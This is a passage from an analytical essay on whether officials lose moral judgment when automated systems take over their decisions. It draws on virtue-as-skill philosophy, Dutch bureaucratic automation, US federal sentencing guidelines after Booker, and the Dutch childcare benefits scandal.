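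Shen and Tamkin also had no group that got help from a person, so we can't tell from their study whether an AI assistant is worse for learning than a colleague or no different. Trainee officers have always been able to ask a colleague whether a letter counts as good cause, and some will have copied the answer without thinking about it.

Above all, these experiments measured technical learning, where mistakes are usually visible. The developers without AI learned from their errors because the computer displayed an error message. A trainee officer seldom hears about the payments she wrongly stops, so she might not have learned much from those cases even without the system. In that case, automation would deprive her of less learning.

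## Whether moral judgment decays as other skills do

The beginners in these experiments were learning programming or mathematics, and the veterans flew aircraft, examined bowels or kept accounts. The results apply to a benefits officer's moral judgment only if it resembles those skills in improving with practice and declining without it. Philosophers have long compared virtue with skill, but mostly to explain how people acquire virtue, and it is a further claim that people could also lose it through disuse.

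### Virtue as a practical skill

In *Virtue, Skill and Vice*, the philosopher Julia Annas (2015) follows Aristotle, who thought that people learn to be just in the way they learn to build. A learner does what experienced builders do and gradually learns to do it well. Annas says that virtue and building both require learning from people who already know how. Both also involve what she calls the drive to aspire, which is the learner's wish to understand the point of what she is doing, make the skill her own and keep improving.

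*Intelligent Virtue*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Annas's book of that name, explains that only a learner who grasps the reasons behind her teachers' actions will decide correctly in new contexts. A trainee who has watched a senior officer accept a hospital letter as an excuse for a missed deadline can do the same with the next hospital letter. To deal with a house fire, the trainee has to know that the letter counted because a deadline can't motivate somebody who is unable to respond to it. This kind of skill is more than habit because, as Adams (2015) puts it in his comments on the book, intelligence guides a virtuous act as the person performs it, even when she doesn't think through every step again.

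The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, gave a different account of expertise in *Towards a Phenomenology of Ethical Expertise* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1991). They began with morally neutral skills such as chess, where they saw learners move through five stages from novice to expert. A novice follows rules, while an expert has met so many situations that she responds to each one directly. They thought ethics worked the same way, so that relying on principles is a mark of the beginner. An expert officer who read the file with the hospital letter would see the stoppage as wrong without applying a definition of "good cause".

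Annas thinks an expert should be able to explain what she does, whereas the Dreyfus brothers' expert may have nothing to say beyond "it looked wrong". *Knowing more than we can tell* finds problems with both views and argues that skilled people can put only part of what they perceive into words. The disagreement matters for automation. If the Dreyfus brothers are right, a benefits officer needs many varied cases, and a system that takes most of them away does serious harm. If Annas is right, the officer might keep much of her skill by discussing a few cases a month with a colleague who asks for her reasons. A Dreyfus expert who fell out of practice might also go back to following rules, as novices do. That would be the worst way for a benefits officer to decline, because exceptional cases are those where the rule gives the wrong result.

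Losing moral skill wouldn't make the officer a bad person. Annas argues that people don't acquire vices the way they acquire skills, since nobody looks back on an action and asks whether she was cowardly enough. She also observes that a cruel person may read other people as sensitively as a tactful one does, which fits Vallor's view that moral skill and good intentions are separable, so a person can have one without the other.

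Annas contrasts a person who fails to help and later regrets it with one who never thinks of helping. An officer who confirms an unfair stoppage and feels bad about it has evidently noticed the unfairness. But a clear conscience is no evidence that an officer still has the skill, because one who has lost it would feel the same as one who had read the file carefully and rightly concluded that the stoppage was fair.

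### What counts as getting it right

Nick Schuster, who wrote with Lazar about attention as a moral skill, argues in *The Skill Model* (2023) that the comparison with skill creates a dilemma for philosophers who use it and also hold that right acts are right because a virtuous person would do them. These philosophers claim that her virtue helps to explain why the act is right. This is stronger than the claim, which anyone can accept, that she is good evidence of what is right, as an experienced colleague might be.

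Ordinary skills, by contrast, have standards that don't depend on the skilled person. A cook is good at frying eggs because she reliably produces set whites and a runny yolk, and her reputation doesn't improve an egg with raw whites. She can also use those standards to learn, by looking at the egg and adjusting the heat next time. So a philosopher who wants to explain moral judgment as a skill has to accept moral standards that don't depend on the virtuous person, which means giving up the theory's distinctive claim that they do. Rejecting such standards saves the theory, but then comparisons with cooking and cycling no longer explain how people make good moral judgments or improve at making them.

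Schuster considers some possible solutions. Jason Swartwood compares practical wisdom to the expertise of firefighters, who have to balance the safety of the crew, the residents and the building. Matt Stichter replies that a firefighter's goals are given, while practical wisdom includes working out which goals are worth having. Stichter also concedes that the goal of living well is so broad and vague that it is hard to see how anyone would get feedback on it. Cheng-hung Tsai argues that ordinary skills have open goals too, because a competitive swimmer and someone who swims for therapy will have different ideas of what it means to swim well.

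None of this rules out moral skill. The dilemma concerns a theory of what makes acts right, and Schuster's *A Deontological Model of Moral Skill* develops an account of moral skill for philosophers who think of morality in terms of duties. A benefits officer is also better placed than somebody trying to live well, because the regulations give her a fairly definite purpose.

But the dilemma does show that anyone who claims moral skill has decayed must assume a standard independent of the officer. Without one, nobody can say whether her judgments have become worse or only changed. Suppose she used to excuse one missed deadline in five and now excuses one in ten. She may have lost skill, or she may have thought about it and become stricter. People agree enough about the hospital letter to speak of a decline in that case, but they may not agree enough about a claimant with a mediocre excuse and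 three earlier missed deadlines.

### Moral practice outside work

Moral judgment differs from radio navigation in that people use it all day. The pilots had no occasion to find a radio beacon once they had left the cockpit. A benefits officer goes home to a son who says he forgot his homework because he was ill, and a sister who missed a birthday because her car broke down. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle thought this kind of constant use explained why people don't forget virtue. He wrote that virtuous activities last better even than scientific knowledge, because good people spend their lives in them most continuously. If he was right, a system that took over the officer's decisions at work would remove only a small part of her moral practice. (His explanation also implies that virtue could fade in someone who really did stop.)

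Hovd makes a related objection to Vallor's claim that soldiers can learn military virtue only in war. He argues that the claim holds only if military virtue has nothing in common with civilian virtue. If military courage is just courage in a military setting, a moderately virtuous recruit already has most of what she needs and has to learn how to apply it. Hovd also objects that if only people with experience of war can judge how soldiers should act, the US Congress is no better able to oversee its army than an inexperienced supervisor is to oversee autonomous weapons.

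He takes one example from *Army of None*, by the former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre. In 2004 Scharre was in a sniper team on the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan when a girl of about five or six came towards them with some goats. She was spotting for Taliban fighters, which, Scharre writes, made her a lawful target. Nobody in the team suggested shooting her, either then or when they discussed the failed mission afterwards. They didn't need previous experience of child spotters to know that shooting her would be wrong.

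Hovd's main example is Hugh Thompson, whom Vallor herself had presented as a model of military virtue. On 16 March 1968, American soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people in the Vietnamese village of Son My, in what became known as the My Lai massacre. Thompson, a warrant officer supporting the operation with his helicopter crew, realised what was happening and landed between the advancing soldiers and the fleeing villagers. Drawing on Trent Angers's biography, Hovd points out that Thompson grew up in Georgia in a family that valued discipline and integrity and denounced the racism around them. He had also been a boy scout and active in the Episcopal church. Hovd thinks it plausible that a person with this background could supervise autonomous weapons well.

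The example makes it hard to believe that Thompson learned everything he needed in combat. But a biography can't show which part of his life made the difference, and many of the soldiers who did the killing had presumably also grown up with churches and scout troops. Unlike the benefits officer, Thompson didn't need a trained eye to see that something was wrong once he understood what he was looking at. He was unusual because he had the courage to land. The supervisor of a cyber defence system in Vallor's example must judge whether a counterattack on a foreign network would be proportionate, which requires knowledge that no upbringing supplies.

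Hovd, whose own worry is what technology does to military institutions, accepts part of this. He says that people in an unfamiliar setting may have to learn new practical skills before they understand what is going on, but he denies that lacking those skills leaves them unable to recognise right and wrong. For the officer with the hospital letter, though, practical skill and moral recognition are hard to separate. She may be able to recognise unfairness in general, but she has to connect two dates before she can see that this case is unfair.

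### General conscience and knowledge of the field

A middle position is that people keep their general conscience but gradually lose their knowledge of what is unusual in a particular field. The officer would still believe that it is unfair to punish people for things they couldn't help. But she might no longer know that the admission date is on the second page of a discharge summary, or that the fire service takes three weeks to send a letter. Everyday moral practice, such as being fair to her children, can't teach her those things.

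Cash and colleagues distinguish vulnerable skills from sturdier basic abilities, which gives this division some support. They accept that schooling seems to change even the basic abilities modestly. But their article is a three-page overview that doesn't discuss morality, and conscience isn't clearly a basic ability in their sense. Conscience includes caring about other people, and someone could have an excellent working memory without that.

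They also describe an experiment that shows how knowledge could decline while concern stayed the same. Participants learned about a topic from either an AI or a Google search, then wrote advice for a friend without any help. Those who had used AI spent less time learning, learned less, and wrote shorter and less helpful advice, though they presumably cared just as much about their friend. Similarly, an officer who read only the system's summaries of files might know less about claimants' lives than one who read their letters. However, the experiment covered a single session, so it can't show what happens over several years.

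Agencies could test the middle position by giving officers two versions of the same case. In one, officers read a short paragraph saying that the claimant was in hospital when the form was due, then decide whether to stop the payment. In the other, the same facts are scattered through a forty-page file. If officers who have relied on the system for years have lost only their knowledge of the field, they should do as well as other officers on the paragraph but worse on the file. If their conscience has faded too, they should do worse on both.

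Critics might say that the skill lost on this view isn't moral. Knowing how hospitals lay out their letters is clerical knowledge, so losing it would be ordinary deskilling with unfair results. This is partly a dispute about words, since noticing what matters morally is part of moral skill, and the officer can't do that without the clerical knowledge. The claimant loses her money either way. But the objection does imply that a course in ethics would probably do little for an officer who no longer knows how to read a file. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* suggests that attention to virtue and self-reflection may help people notice their capacities declining. That seems unlikely to work here, because the officer would see nothing wrong with her conscience.

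Even the claim that narrow technical skills fade is less secure than Cash and colleagues suggest. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the field evidence that people do worse once AI is removed as one contested observational study (the Polish one), a template from aviation and some small or correlational findings. It sets this against a large body of research on earlier technologies that points the other way. It also cites a pragmatic randomised trial in which endoscopists found no more adenomas with the same class of AI than without it, which makes it harder to argue that they had come to depend on it.

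### How good the skill was

An officer can't lose a skill she never had. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, sets out two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment has to be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt and clear feedback. Kahneman and Klein agreed on these conditions despite coming from opposing traditions. Kahneman had studied errors of judgment, while Klein had studied firefighters and others who decide well under pressure. They also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel equally sure whether or not they have had the chance to learn.

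The benefits office partly meets the condition about regularity. An admission date before the deadline is a reliable sign that something is wrong with a stoppage, and an officer could learn to look for it. Other exceptional cases are unlike anything she has seen, so no earlier pattern would help her.

Feedback is the bigger problem, since officials seldom learn which of their refusals were unjust. Suppose an officer wrongly stops ten payments a year. Three of the claimants appeal, two of them win, and the appeals office tells her about one of those, eight months later. After fifteen years she has had fifteen corrections, fewer than someone learning to fry eggs could get in a weekend. She is also least likely to hear about the most instructive cases, because someone who was too ill to return a form may well be too ill to challenge the decision.

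The skill may therefore have been weaker than people who worry about deskilling suppose. Officers who worked before the system might sincerely remember being good at reading a file, even though nobody had ever told them how often they were wrong. Lipsky's account of officials who got through their caseloads with routines and stereotypes also supports this view.

People who worry about moral deskilling can reply that outcomes aren't the only source of feedback. If a colleague points to a hospital letter that the officer has overlooked, she sees her mistake immediately and doesn't need a tribunal to confirm it.

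*Rituals and Machines* (2019), a paper on robots and digital assistants, offers a further reply. It accepts that Vallor's argument rests on the skill model, and so on practice and appropriate feedback, but objects that this model makes deskilling the individual's problem. It proposes instead a Confucian account, on which people become virtuous by taking part in *li*, the rituals and courtesies of a shared way of life. *Li* prescribes in detail how a person in a given role should treat others, and everybody can see whether she does. An office where officers read and discuss one another's notes would provide similar feedback, and newcomers could learn a good deal from it without ever finding out how a claim ended. The weakness of this kind of feedback is that colleagues can share a mistake. If the office has always refused claimants whose homes burned down, newcomers will learn to refuse them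 too.

A modest skill may also be worth protecting. An officer who catches only half of twenty exceptional cases a year still keeps ten people from losing money they should get. Automation could make her feedback even poorer, for example if claimants start complaining to a helpline instead of to the person who made the decision.

Still, if officials were never very good at spotting unjust refusals, they won't be very good at spotting a machine's either. An agency that relied on them to do so would be making a mistake from the day it installed the system. The claim that people lose this skill would then be largely wrong, but relying on them to correct the machine would be just as worrying.

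### What researchers have measured

Researchers have collected very little direct evidence of moral deskilling. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* covers 937 papers, 584 of them empirical, but only 21 of the empirical papers focus on AI. It discusses moral deskilling in two paragraphs, and its closest evidence is one quasi-experimental classroom study with a modest effect, which the reviewers think is consistent with AI displacing human interaction and reflective work. They searched only for harmful effects and didn't assess the quality of the studies, which should have made any evidence of moral deskilling easier to find, but they found mostly conceptual and narrative reviews. However, their search for the initial papers ended in August 2025, and people have had little time to lose skills through using the latest systems.

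Research on professional education suggests that moral skill can be measured, and that the lack of evidence has some other cause. In the 1980s, Muriel Bebeau and her colleagues at the University of Minnesota developed a test of ethical sensitivity for dental students. The students listened to recorded conversations between dentists and patients, then responded as if they were the dentist. Nobody told them what the ethical problem was, so the test measured whether they noticed it. Scores differed considerably between students, and teaching could raise them. They were only modestly related to how well students reasoned about dilemmas already described to them. An agency could give benefits officers a similar test, using real files, before installing a system and again some years later.

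Without a comparison group, though, a fall in scores would be weak evidence that machines were responsible, because moral judgment can change without them. In 2003 Johane Patenaude and her colleagues reported on students at a Canadian medical school, whom they had tested at the start of their training and again after three years. Most of the students reasoned about moral dilemmas at roughly the same level as before, and the group's average score fell slightly, although young adults in education usually improve. These tests measure how people justify their answers to hypothetical dilemmas, not whether they would spot a letter in a file. But medical students meet illness, fear and difficult choices throughout their training, and if that didn't improve their reasoning, handling real cases doesn't reliably build every part of moral skill. Hospital hierarchies may even have taught them to conform,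 and strict supervisors might do the same to officers in a benefits office that gave up its software.

### Effects that resemble deskilling

People may also behave worse when they delegate to machines even if they have lost no skill. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) summarises experiments that Nils Köbis and colleagues published in 2025. Participants requested more dishonest behaviour when they could give a machine a general goal or some training examples than when they had to specify each action. The machines also carried out fully unethical instructions much more often than human delegates did.

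The participants presumably still knew what dishonesty was, but a vague goal let them benefit from it without asking for it directly. A manager could do something similar by giving the claims system a savings target and never telling anyone to stop a hospital patient's payment. Having to approve each stoppage by name might be enough to make her behave better, even with no practice in moral judgment.

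Ao and Wu's own paper concerns a third possibility, in which nobody's character changes but the mixture of people in the population does. They model people who meet at random and play a Prisoner's Dilemma through AI agents. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Some people are selfish. Others are conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction from mutual cooperation and will cooperate if they think the other person is likely enough to do so. The probability they require is

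κ = (P − S) / (R + b − T + P − S)

where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector, while b is the extra satisfaction. If T is 5, R is 3, P is 1, S is 0 and b is 3, then κ is one half. In a population where 30 per cent are conditional cooperators, nobody cooperates without AI, and everyone gets 1.

Now suppose that people can choose a "moral AI", which cannot defect, and that others can see who is using it. A conditional cooperator who meets a user knows that cooperation is safe, so both get 3. But a selfish person who meets a user can defect and get 5, leaving the user with nothing. Ao and Wu assume that preferences that bring higher material payoffs become more common over time. Selfishness therefore spreads, and eventually there are too few conditional cooperators for anyone to want the moral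 AI.

Ao and Wu say explicitly that this isn't erosion within a person. A conditional cooperator in their model keeps the same preferences throughout each interaction, and practice plays no part. The result also depends on people having to deal with whomever they meet. If they can refuse, there is an equilibrium in which both types adopt the moral AI and turn away anyone who doesn't use it, and selfish people no longer become more common.

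## Officials who lost the power to make exceptions

Officials may also stop making exceptions because their institution no longer lets them. If the institution later gives the power back, researchers can see whether officials still know how to use it. Something close to this happened in the United States, where Congress took away most of federal judges' discretion over sentences in the 1980s and the Supreme Court gave much of it back in 2005. Dutch benefits offices and English child protection services have since tried to restore discretion, but there is much less data on the results.

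### From deciding cases to running a system

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how discretion disappeared from two Dutch agencies over about thirty years. Officials at one of them, which awarded student grants, once judged for themselves whether an applicant was gifted enough and poor enough to qualify. They estimated the income of shopkeepers who kept no proper accounts, and sometimes telephoned students to ask how they were getting on. They could also be arbitrary. A girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car might decide that he could pay for his own education.

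The office installed its first computers in the mid-1960s, to store information and print decisions. Before it could print letters from a template, it had to standardise the earlier steps. It needed fixed categories of decision, and to sort applicants into them, it had to collect the same facts about everyone. By the early 1980s officials could only accept or reject what the computer proposed, and in practice they pressed a button to accept it. In 1986 a new law set out the assessment in great detail, and form processors replaced the officials. The computer decided each application, and a person looked at it only if the student objected. About ten years later students began to enter their own data, so the form processors' jobs started to disappear too.

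Bovens and Zouridis call the original office a street-level bureaucracy, after Lipsky. In a screen-level bureaucracy, staff work through a computer that makes most of the decisions. In a system-level bureaucracy, nobody handles individual cases unless a citizen complains, and the most important staff are those who design and maintain the software. The benefits officer with the hospital letter works at the screen level, so she still handles individual cases.

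The other Dutch agency collected traffic fines. Before 1990 a police officer who stopped a speeding driver could let him off with a warning, and a prosecutor or judge could later consider why he had been speeding. Then cameras and computers took over most of the work, and the law set the fine regardless of the circumstances. A driver who could prove that a road sign had been missing could once get his fine reduced, but the new law didn't allow this. His case is exceptional in the strict sense, because the fine is meant to make drivers respect a limit, and he had no way of knowing what the limit was.

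Bovens and Zouridis didn't measure anyone's skill, but the order of events suggests that the agency lost it as experienced staff left. An official who pressed the button in 1983 might well have remembered how to assess a student, even though it was no longer part of the job, but a form processor who joined in 1987 never learned how. A few people in the objections department still judged individual cases, but when they retired, the agency would have had to replace them with people who had never decided an ordinary application.

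The change also had advantages. A computer doesn't take into account whether an applicant came by car. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when an expert system fully supported them. Most of the remaining errors occurred where the system gave incomplete support and officials relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis therefore suspect that the screen-level office may be the worst of the three from a constitutional point of view. Officials there no longer exercise their own judgment, although it is still needed for the cases the software can't handle.

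These agencies still exercised discretion, because somebody had to turn the law into software. The designers of the student grants system, for example, had to interpret the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation. A designer's mistake affects every student at once, whereas an unfair official affected only the students whose cases he handled. But a court can also correct the designer's mistake for everybody at once.

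Both agencies handled huge numbers of cases under rules of the form "if this, then that". Bovens and Zouridis left open whether the same would happen in teaching, nursing or policing.

### Sentencing by table

American federal judges lost sentencing discretion to written guidelines rather than to a machine. Until the 1980s they could choose almost any sentence up to the legal maximum, and higher courts rarely reviewed their choices. Judges used this freedom very differently. In a 1974 study, judges read identical reports on a set of defendants, and one judge gave a defendant three years while another gave the same defendant twenty. Congress responded by creating the US Sentencing Commission, whose Federal Sentencing Guidelines applied to crimes committed after 1 November 1987.

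The Guidelines are essentially a table with 43 rows for the seriousness of the offence and six columns for the defendant's criminal record. A judge looks up the starting level for the crime (4 for trespass, 32 for kidnapping) and adjusts it for facts such as the use of a gun (Yang 2013, *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime*). The judge then adds up points for earlier convictions and reads the sentencing range, in months, from the table. The top of the range can exceed the bottom by only six months or 25 per cent, whichever is greater. A judge could depart from the range for aggravating or mitigating circumstances, but had to justify doing so to an appeal court.

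A sentencing table with 258 cells will treat some very different people alike. Nancy Gertner, then a federal judge in Massachusetts, gave several examples in *Testimony of Judge Nancy Gertner* (2009). The column for the lightest criminal record included both people who had never been arrested and people who had served short sentences, although the first group is much less likely to reoffend. After 2003, when defendants asked for leniency because the crime was out of character, someone who had swallowed drugs and carried them across a border for a small fee was in the same position as someone who had carried them in a briefcase for a huge profit. The share of federal defendants who got probation fell from nearly half before the Guidelines to about 15 per cent by the mid-1990s.

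The best-known critique is *Fear of Judging*, in which Kate Stith, a law professor, and José Cabranes, a federal appeals judge, argued that the Guidelines had dehumanised sentencing and failed to cure the inequities they were meant to cure. They thought judges should exercise judgment, which had traditionally been considered their central task. *Allegorical Critique of Federal Sentencing* (2005) likewise argues that the Guidelines largely prevented trial courts from exercising moral judgment, by letting them consider only a few factors. But *Rules for Sentencing Revolutions*, a review of *Fear of Judging*, objected that a system giving judges almost exclusive authority would fail just as completely. The 1974 study gives that objection some support, because if two judges read the same file and choose sentences seventeen years apart, at least one of them isn't judging it well.

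In *The U.S. Sentencing Guidelines*, a talk given at a conference on the Guidelines, Cabranes (2000) complained of the "robotics of judging". He also described how prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges got round the rules. More than 90 per cent of federal convictions came from guilty pleas. The two sides could agree on a version of the facts that led to a lower sentencing range, and sometimes withheld information that would have raised it. The judge could then approve the deal and claim for the record to be applying the Guidelines, although everyone present knew otherwise.

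This suggests that some judges still recognised cases where the table gave the wrong sentence, but could act on that judgment only by hiding it. However, a plea bargain isn't always a response to injustice. A prosecutor may offer one to save time or win a defendant's cooperation. Because the lawyers propose the deal, the judge may also only have to approve an exception that the lawyers noticed.

Cabranes said in 2000 that more than half of active federal judges had taken office since the Guidelines came into force, and that even fewer prosecutors than judges had known any other system. In 2009, Gertner told the Commission that the vast majority of judges "know only Guideline sentencing". Most judges had therefore had little practice in deciding sentences freely, which moral skill may require.

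### When judges got their discretion back

On 12 January 2005 the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Booker* that the mandatory Guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, and made them advisory. Trial judges still had to calculate the range, but could now choose a sentence outside it. Two decisions in December 2007 gave them more freedom. *Gall* required appeal courts to defer to trial judges' sentencing decisions, and *Kimbrough* allowed trial judges to reject the Commission's policies.

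After the change, the judge gave Freddie Joe Booker himself the same 30-year sentence as before and told his lawyer that Booker would never be too old for crime (Althouse, 2005, *Booker, who won in the Supreme Court, gets the same 30-year sentence*). The judge gave a reason and may have thought thirty years was right all along, so the repeated sentence is not clear evidence that he had forgotten how to depart from the table.

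Gertner worried mainly that judges would fail to use their discretion when they should, because they had learned to think of sentencing as applying the Guidelines. She complained that the Commission had just held a conference at which it reassured judges that everyone was still complying. Even so, in a 2010 Commission survey, 75 per cent of trial judges said the advisory Guidelines best achieved the purposes of sentencing, and 3 per cent preferred the mandatory ones. Stith also came to defend the advisory system. In an article with Baron-Evans, a lawyer for the federal public defenders, she opposed calls for a "fix" that would restrict judges again.

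Crystal Yang, then at the University of Chicago, studied how judges sentenced defendants. Many courthouses assign cases to judges at random, so over time the judges in a courthouse should see similar defendants. If one judge's sentences are consistently longer, the defendants are unlikely to be the reason. Yang tested whether the assignment looked random and kept 163 courthouses with about 270,000 cases from 2000 to 2009. She then estimated how much longer a defendant's sentence would be under a judge one standard deviation harsher than the courthouse average.

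| Period | Legal position | Extra months, all cases | Extra months, cases without a mandatory minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2000 to April 2003 | Guidelines mandatory | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| May 2003 to January 2005 | Guidelines mandatory, stricter review of departures | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| January 2005 to November 2007 | Guidelines advisory | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| December 2007 to September 2009 | Guidelines advisory, more deferential review | 5.3 | 3.3 |

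Yang's summary in the published article, *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime* (2014), is that differences between judges have doubled since the Guidelines became advisory. But the working paper's figures show that about half of the increase had already happened by January 2005, when the Guidelines were still binding. Some crimes also carry a mandatory minimum, a lowest sentence set by Congress that judges must normally respect whatever the Guidelines recommend. In cases without one, the figures show that judges differed about as much just before *Booker* as at the end of the study.

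The change is clearer in how often judges made exceptions. Yang counted sentences below the recommended range, except those where the prosecution had asked for leniency because the defendant had helped with another case. Just before *Booker*, a judge one standard deviation more lenient than the courthouse average was 3.2 percentage points more likely to give such a sentence. After *Booker*, *Gall* and *Kimbrough* had given judges more freedom, the difference was 7.4 points.

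### Older and newer judges

Yang also compared judges appointed after *Booker* with those appointed before it. The newer judges were 4.6 percentage points more likely to go below the range without a request from the prosecution, and 7.1 points more likely in cases without a mandatory minimum. She suggests that the earlier appointees were more "anchored" to the Guidelines because they had spent years applying them as binding rules.

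The judges who had worked under mandatory rules made fewer exceptions once they were free to make them. This might be read as evidence of moral deskilling, since judges would also make fewer exceptions if they had lost the ability to recognise exceptional cases or had never acquired it.

But lack of practice is a poor explanation for the difference. A judge who joined in 1995 began to sentence with real discretion in January 2005, a year before one who joined in 2006. The newer judge had no more experience of sentencing freely and much less experience of defendants, so if practice were what mattered, she should have been the one who stuck to the range. The mandatory years seem to have affected the older judge, more likely by leaving him with a habit of following the range, or a belief that it was usually fair, than by making him less able to recognise exceptional cases.

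Judges who joined the bench before 1987 would be the best test of whether an old skill returns, because they had once sentenced freely. The evidence on them conflicts. Yang found that over the whole decade they were 2.7 percentage points less likely than other judges to sentence below the range. The gap may have closed after *Booker*, but her estimates are too imprecise to tell. She also cites a study by Joshua Fischman and Max Schanzenbach that found judges from before the Guidelines more likely to depart from them. By 2005, those still serving had been on the bench for at least seventeen years, and the judges who most disliked the Guidelines may have retired or avoided criminal cases.

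Anchoring is people's tendency to keep their estimates close to a number they have already seen, even when they try to think independently. *"Anchoring Effect" and "Blind Spot" Biases* (2014) argues that judges anchor on the recommended range without noticing. That would help to explain why sentences stayed fairly close to the Guidelines after 2005. It doesn't by itself explain why older judges stayed closer, because newer judges calculated the same range before choosing a sentence. Years of treating the range as binding might have strengthened the effect.

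The two groups may also have differed in ways unrelated to the Guidelines. Nearly all the judges who joined between 2005 and 2009 were George W. Bush's appointees. Yang compared them with judges Bush had appointed before *Booker* and still found a difference, so the president's preferences don't seem to be the cause. But newer judges are younger, and the lawyers Bush chose in 2006 may have known that the job now involved more discretion and liked that. Many of them must have learned federal sentencing as lawyers under the mandatory system, so it's less clear that they were new to it when they became judges. Yang notes that the difference might be temporary, since eventually no judge will remember the mandatory Guidelines.

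Leaving out cases with a mandatory minimum reduces the measured differences between judges by a fifth to a half, depending on the period. Yang thinks prosecutors decided whether to bring charges that carried a mandatory minimum partly based on who the judge was, perhaps by adding them after the court had assigned the case. If so, some of the discretion that Congress took from judges had gone to prosecutors, who kept it after 2005.

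### Exceptions for the right people

A judge's rate of exceptions, like an override rate, doesn't show how well she recognises exceptional cases. The newer judges might have made their extra exceptions for people their colleagues would have missed, or for ordinary defendants they felt sorry for.

Some of the new exceptions may have been poorly chosen. *Free at Last* (Yang, 2015) reported that after *Booker*, black defendants got about two months more than comparable white defendants, and that racial disparities were greater among judges who had joined the bench after the ruling. If so, the judges who used their discretion most also used it less fairly. *The Effects of United States v. Booker* (American Judges Association, 2013) found no evidence that racial disparity had grown. It followed cases from arrest to sentence, so it could account for prosecutors' earlier decisions, and it tried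 harder to separate the effect of the ruling from other trends. But the dispute about the overall trend doesn't settle how newer judges compare with older ones.

Politics also seems to have influenced the exceptions. After *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, judges appointed by Democratic presidents became 2.2 percentage points more likely to go below the range, relative to Republican appointees in the same courthouse. Both groups might have been equally good at spotting unusual defendants but disagreed about how many deserved a shorter sentence. In signal detection theory, this would mean they may have had the same sensitivity but different criteria. Yang's data can't separate sensitivity from criteria, because nobody knows which defendants were exceptional.

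The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2019) found a similar pattern in later data. It compared judges within each of 30 cities from 2005 to 2017, and in most of them the length of a sentence depended increasingly on the judge. According to Law360, Oklahoma City was an exception. Judges there came to agree more closely as their sentences fell further below the Guidelines, from about 7 per cent below in 2007–11 to 19 per cent in 2011–17. They may have learned from one another to recognise when the Guidelines were too harsh, or they may have seen a different mix of crimes.

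To get better at making exceptions, judges would need to find out which of their exceptions were good. Gertner suggested a website where judges could look up what colleagues had done in similar cases and why, and said her own district had something like it. She also hoped that appeal courts would help. In *Apprendi/Booker and Anemic Appellate Review* (Gertner, 2021), she concluded that they had largely given up on the task and offered little guidance on what makes a good sentence outside the Guidelines. Congress hasn't provided any either. *Booker v. United States and Its Place in the History*, which looks back over the twenty years since the ruling, notes that Congress never replaced the system the Court left behind.

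American judges who had lacked discretion for most or all of their careers began to use it within a few years of getting it back, and there is no good evidence that the mandatory years had left them unable to see when a sentence was unjust. But sentencing is an unusually favourable case for keeping that ability, because judges still met defendants, heard lawyers argue for leniency and read long reports about people's lives. The Guidelines removed the decision but left nearly everything a judge needs to notice that a case is unusual. Software that summarises files, or decides cases before anyone reads them, removes much of that too.

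### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance. From the mid-2000s until 2019, it wrongly treated large numbers of them as fraudsters or demanded back far more than they owed. Families lost their savings, and some lost their homes. Mark Rutte's government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

People often blame this disaster on an algorithm, and one was involved. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk model to choose which applications staff checked by hand. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and in 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that the officials doing the checks weren't told why the model had given someone a high score. An official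 who knows only that something is supposed to be wrong might easily take an ordinary mistake for fraud.

But the model only helped choose whom to check. The size of the demands came from how lawyers read the statute. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves, and if they couldn't prove that they had paid their full share, the authority treated them as entitled to nothing. A parent who had received €10,000 and could account for all but €100 of her own contribution might have to repay the full €10,000. This could have happened without any software, and a perfectly fair risk model would only have spread the demands more evenly.

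The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the all-or-nothing reading for years. In October 2019 it reversed its position and held that the authority could ask for a proportionate amount, although Parliament hadn't rewritten the relevant provision. The law had arguably always allowed officials to be fair, but they and the court had read it as though it didn't. This is different from losing a skill or having one's authority formally withdrawn. An official who had studied the court's rulings in 2015 would reasonably have concluded that she wasn't allowed to make an exception.

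At least one person inside the authority saw that something was wrong. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser in the benefits department, reviewed the treatment of about 300 families who had used the same childminding agency. The department had stopped their allowances after an anti-fraud team came to suspect the agency. These parents came under suspicion through their childminders, not through the risk model. Palmen wrote in a memo that the department had acted reprehensibly and should compensate the families. Her superiors didn't follow her advice. The parents waited more than two years for compensation, and members of parliament didn't see the memo until 2020.

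Palmen had the judgment but not the authority. Her case is striking, partly because in December 2024 she became the state secretary responsible for compensating the scandal's victims, but it is weak evidence about her colleagues. She was a lawyer whose job was to examine whether the department had acted properly, and she had time to read the files. The staff who processed the claims may have recognised the injustice and kept quiet, or may never have looked at a family's case as a whole. An official who noticed nothing would have left no memo in the archive.

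### Hardship clauses

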